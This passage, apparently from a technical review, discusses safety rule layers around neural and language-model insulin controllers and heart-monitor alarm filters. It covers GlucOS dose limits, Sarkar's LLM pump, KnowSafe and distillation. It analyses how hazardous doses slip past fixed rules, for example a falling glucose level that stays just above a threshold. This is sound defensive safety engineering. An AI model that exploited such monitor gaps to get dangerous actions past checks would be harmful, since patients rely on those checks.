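In the insulin test, however, the proof covered only low glucose. The controller was supposed to keep glucose between about 72 and 198 mg/dl, but the decision module treated only levels below the lower limit as unsafe, because turning off the pump can't prevent high glucose. The decision module also used the same kind of model that simulated the patient, so the test doesn't show what happens when a real patient responds differently from the model.

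### How long can the pump stay off?

Too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. Finkbeiner and colleagues accept a backup that gives no insulin because stopping insulin poses no immediate risk to the patient, but they note that high glucose is harmful in the long run. Such a backup therefore needs a time limit and something to take over afterward.

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an insulin system that uses both rules and a neural network. A simple controller calculates a dose from the present glucose and the insulin on board, while the neural network calculates a dose meant to anticipate meals. The pump normally delivers the network's dose, but the system limits the network's total over the past three hours to what the simple controller would have given plus three hours of the patient's background insulin. If the background rate is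 1 unit an hour, the network can be at most 3 units ahead. If the simple controller would have given 4 units and the network has given 6.5, the network can give another half a unit.

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the limit on 21 simulated patients. The table shows the average share of time the patients' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| Simulated patients | Simple controller | Network without limit | Network with limit |
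|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |

The limit reduced the network's performance by about one percentage point or less for adults and children, but it removed nearly all of the network's advantage for adolescents. The researchers then made the network give ten times the right dose. Without the limit, the patients spent all their time below 70, which would probably have killed them, but the limit kept them in range 78% of the time.

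That is a large improvement, but time in range doesn't show how much of the remaining 22% was low glucose. For the patient in the earlier example, three extra units would lower glucose by 60 mg/dl, which is harmless at 180 but dangerous at 100. The body's own glucose would take the next three hours to make up for the extra insulin. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction could still cause low glucose.

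A second check compares the patient's glucose with the calculated level. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dl an hour faster than expected, for example because of exercise, the system stops insulin. If the difference lasts more than two hours, the last backup is to alert the patient, who may be asleep and has to dose by hand. The check depends on a working glucose sensor, because the researchers assume its readings are genuine.

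Verifying this system involves more than checking the limit. The central dosing function has 25 lines of code, compared with 1,192 in OpenAPS, but all the code that has to be trusted comes to about 5,100 lines. When the researchers translated critical parts into a language for machine-checked proofs, they found nine bugs. All nine were outside the core algorithms, in parts that had seemed less critical, such as the user settings, but they affected the core algorithms in subtle ways. A proof that covered only the readable dosing rule would have missed them.

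Patients can understand the system's low-glucose warning, which fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and extends it by 15 minutes. Six people used only these warnings for two months and spent less time with low glucose than before. Only one person has used the full system to control insulin, so nearly all the evidence for the dose limit comes from simulation.

### Fixed limits around a language model

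Sarkar's language-model insulin controller shows how hazards can get past a rule layer. Its fixed rules reduce any dose that would take insulin on board above the patient's maximum. They also block extra insulin when glucose is near the low range and falling fast, for example below 100 mg/dl and dropping by more than 2 mg/dl a minute. If a dose clearly contradicts the model's explanation, the system ignores the dose, returns to a preset background rate and alerts someone.

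Sarkar writes that this makes the pump "impervious to isolated LLM hallucinations". But simulated adults still had a catastrophic failure rate of 1.6%, with failure defined as glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dl. The rate was 0.35% for a conventional method, which had the advantage of receiving meal information. Among simulated adolescents, the rates were 1.48% for the pump and zero for the conventional method.

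Sarkar doesn't trace the failures to particular gaps in the rules, but some gaps are visible. Suppose glucose is 105 mg/dl and falling by 3 mg/dl a minute. The second rule doesn't apply because glucose is still above 100, so the pump may give a large dose if insulin on board is under its maximum. Ten minutes later, glucose is 75 and the pump can't take the dose back. The rules also only reduce insulin, so no rule corrects the model if it gives too little after a large meal.

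A patient can safely stay on the preset background rate for much longer than with the pump stopped, but the preset rate keeps adding insulin when glucose is already falling. A better rule layer would choose between the two according to the hazard, but it would need to detect both hazards and have a correct glucose reading.

Adding a rule layer to a neural controller lets people see why the layer intervened, but not why the controller makes its ordinary decisions. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* describes another neural controller with a safety layer that keeps doses within a range. When the researchers followed one simulated adolescent for a day, the doses didn't always correspond to the glucose readings and had no clear direct relationship to meals.

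### A neural controller tested on people

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia have tested a neural insulin controller on patients. Veeva's trial registry entry, *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, lists 15 participants, who each used the neural controller and the university's conventional one in random order. Each participant used the neural controller for 18 hours.

In Consultant360's interview *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency*, Kovatchev explains that the network had learned from the conventional controller's data to imitate that controller. The two gave the same results, as the researchers had hoped, and the network needed a sixth of the computing time. It didn't adapt to individual patients during the trial. The "efficiency" in the title of the University of Virginia's announcement, *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances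 Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), therefore seems to refer to computing rather than better treatment.

The trial provides little evidence about rule layers. In 2009, Kovatchev and others proposed a layered artificial pancreas with a separate safety module that could reduce any dose if it predicted danger. In the interview, Kovatchev doesn't mention whether the neural controller kept such a module. Even if it did, a network that closely imitated a good controller would have left the module little to correct. Testing a safety layer requires a controller that makes mistakes, which is why researchers do it in simulation.

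### Rules in the training: KnowSafe

Rules can also shape a network before anyone uses it, as in the 2022 study that penalised networks for contradicting expert rules. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, extend this from predicting hazards to preventing them. Their system works in three steps:

1. Two LSTMs predict the patient's state, one for the next 30 minutes and one for the next two hours. Training penalises predictions that change faster than the body plausibly can. If predicted glucose leaves the range from 70 to 180 mg/dl, the system calculates how much time is left.
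2. A planning program looks for a path back to the target range. It tries out many random sequences of small steps and rejects those that break set limits, such as glucose falling by more than 5 or rising by more than 3 mg/dl in five minutes.
3. Another LSTM turns the path into a series of doses. Training penalises doses that contradict ten readable rules, such as "increase insulin when glucose is high and rising and the little insulin on board is wearing off".

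The researchers repeated 6,545 simulated runs in which a fault or attack had led to a hazard and 11,095 runs that had stayed safe. In the table, "prevented" means that glucose stayed between 70 and 180.

| Method | Hazards prevented | Hazardous runs that still fell below 54 mg/dl |
|---|---|---|
| KnowSafe | 92.8% | 0 |
| Same design without the expert knowledge | 52.7% | 66 |
| Rules alone | 50.9% | 370 |
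| A single network that outputs doses | 85.4% | 39 |

Zhou and colleagues explain that the rules specify the right action but not the right amount. Suppose glucose is 200 mg/dl, the target is 120, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 20. The rule "increase insulin" is correct, but one extra unit leaves glucose at 180, while eight lower it to 40. Four units would reach the target here, but the right amount varies with the patient and with how much insulin is still active in the body.

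The missing amounts explain only part of the result. With rules alone, glucose still rose too high in 27% of the hazardous runs and fell too low in 22%. For low glucose, the rules mostly recommend stopping insulin, which doesn't require choosing an amount. Some of the lows may have followed an excessive correction of high glucose. Others may have happened because the warning came too late, since the rules gave less advance warning than KnowSafe did.

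The 52.7% figure doesn't represent all neural networks. The last network in the table had no expert rules and prevented 85.4% of hazards, but it intervened in 96.9% of the safe runs and caused new hazards in 21.3% of them, or about 2,400 runs. KnowSafe's main advantage over this network is that it rarely intervenes when patients are safe. It intervened in 5.4% of safe runs and caused no new hazards.

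When the researchers kept the predictions but replaced the planner and the dose network with a single LSTM trained on the rules, the system still prevented 88.5% of hazards, so the planner added about four percentage points. The design without expert knowledge gave about as much warning as KnowSafe but prevented far fewer hazards, so early warning alone wasn't enough.

All the prevention results come from simulated patients who didn't eat or exercise. Glucose can easily rise by more than 3 mg/dl in five minutes after a meal, so the planner's limits would need to change for daytime use. The researchers used records from real patients to test only the glucose predictions, which had typical errors of 6 to 8 mg/dl. In the simulators, the errors ranged from 0.4 to 7 mg/dl, depending on the simulator and on how far ahead the network predicted.

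KnowSafe is also harder to verify than a rule layer. A penalty in training makes a network less likely to break a rule but doesn't prevent it from doing so. An engineer would have to verify three LSTMs or, more simply, check every dose against the ten rules before it reaches the pump. The alarm can show the patient the predicted hazard and the proposed doses, and the rules can provide a reason for raising or lowering insulin, but not for choosing a dose of 1.2 units instead of 0.8.

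KnowSafe is also harder to update than a rule layer, where an engineer can change a threshold without changing the network. Its rules have influenced the network's weights, so a changed rule takes full effect only after retraining. The researchers say that changes in the patient or the device also require recalibration or retraining. The design produces better doses but loses much of what makes rules easy to maintain.

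### A network that removes false alarms

Some implanted heart monitors combine a simple rule with a neural network. The implant has to run for years on a small battery, so it uses a simple rule, such as checking for irregular intervals between heartbeats. It sends the recordings it flags to a server, where a neural network discards likely false alarms before a doctor sees them.

The network can remove alarms but can't add any, which leads to a simple formula:

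share of episodes reported = share the rule catches × share of those the network keeps

Suppose patients have 100 real episodes. The rule catches 98 and also flags 400 harmless recordings. The network then checks the flagged recordings, keeping 98% of the real alarms and removing 80% of the false ones, so the doctor receives about 96 real alarms and 80 false ones. The share of alarms that are real rises from 20% to 55%, but the miss rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Improving the network can't recover episodes the rule never flagged, but an engineer can catch some of them by making the rule more sensitive, because the network will remove many of the extra false alarms.

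The insulin experiments included a filter of this kind, the LSTM that estimated the time left before a hazard. The combined miss rate cannot be calculated because the number of correct alarms the LSTM removed is not available.

The filter also weakens the argument for a simple monitor. If a network can suppress the rule's alarms, it becomes part of the monitor. If it sometimes discards real alarms, Littlewood and Rushby's bound is no better than the controller's failure rate. An engineer can keep the bound for the most serious hazards by letting the filter act only on less urgent alarms. In an insulin pump, the filter might delay a warning about slowly rising glucose but would never delay an alarm from rule 10, which requires insulin to stop when glucose is very low.

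Testing the filter requires real alarms, usually 299 of them. A patient with one real hazard a week would take almost six years to produce that many, so the data would have to come from many patients.

Engineers can retrain the neural network filter without changing the rule, and any new errors can affect only cases the rule has flagged. For the alarms that remain, a doctor can still see which condition the rule detected. Finding out why an alarm was missing requires examining the network, which is possible only if the system stores what the filter discarded.

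### Copying a network into rules

Engineers can also use a method called distillation, in which they run a network on many situations, record its outputs and fit a decision tree or rule list to them. This readable copy then replaces the network. Rudin's objection to explanations that don't match the network doesn't apply, because the copy makes the decisions.

A set of rules that closely copies a neural network may be too large to read. Suppose that, for glucose between 70 and 170 mg/dl and up to 5 units of insulin on board, a network classifies an increase in insulin as unsafe whenever glucose is below 70 + 20 × insulin on board. This boundary is a sloping line, but an ordinary decision tree compares one quantity at a time with a fixed number, so it can only approximate the line with steps. If the tree divides the glucose range into five equal bands and uses the best insulin threshold in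 each, its classification differs from the network's in 5% of cases spread evenly over these ranges. Reducing that to 1% takes 25 bands.

Half of these disagreements are missed alarms. The engineer can avoid them by placing each threshold at the safe end of its step, but this doubles the total disagreement, all of which is then extra alarms. This example has only two inputs. If the boundary depended on three other quantities and the tree divided each into 25 bands, there would be 25³ = 15,625 combinations. Sarkar similarly warns that a tree may need thousands of branching points to match a neural insulin controller, which would make it unreadable for doctors, though still possible to verify. In the two-input case, a person could write the sloping line as a formula, which is shorter than either tree.

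Copying a controller is also difficult because a small error in one dose changes the patient's glucose. The copy may soon face situations that weren't in its training data, where it makes larger errors. One remedy is to run the copy, record the original network's output for each situation that arises, and add these examples to the training data. A monitor that only raises alarms largely avoids this problem, because its errors don't directly change the patient's glucose.

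The Virginia researchers copied a conventional insulin algorithm into a neural network, rather than the reverse, and measured how closely the two matched. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a later version of the network takes up 11 kilobytes, about 300 times less than the previous one. Its small automatic doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units in 99% of cases, and they didn't differ when glucose was below 70. Six adults who used it for a week without announcing meals spent 68% of the time with glucose in range and 1.6% below 70.

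Differences of that size are tiny for a single dose, but they could add up. If the network gave 0.032 units too much every five minutes, the patient would get about 9 extra units a day. The errors probably go in both directions and mostly cancel out, but comparing single doses can't show that. Someone who copies a network into rules should therefore also compare results over whole days, as Screven and colleagues did when they moved an insulin algorithm to another programming language.

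The language models in Sarkar's study learned to copy a neural controller, and the better copy had a lower failure rate in adults than the original (1.6% versus 2.79%). Sarkar suggests that turning doses into text smoothed out the original's most extreme reactions. The fixed safety rules may also have contributed.

The engineer has to verify any copy separately, whatever its form, because a proof about the network doesn't apply to the copy. The copy can also reproduce the network's mistakes, such as predicting that insulin raises glucose. A doctor might notice that mistake in a small tree and correct it by hand. But if the engineer later retrains the network and copies it again, the correction is lost, and the new tree may have quite different branches.

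For the insulin monitor, there is little reason to distill rules from a network, because the twelve rules with thresholds fitted directly to data were at least as accurate as the networks in most comparisons. Distillation is more attractive where a network clearly does better, as in the driving experiment, but a readable copy of that network would be worth having only if the copy kept most of its advantage.
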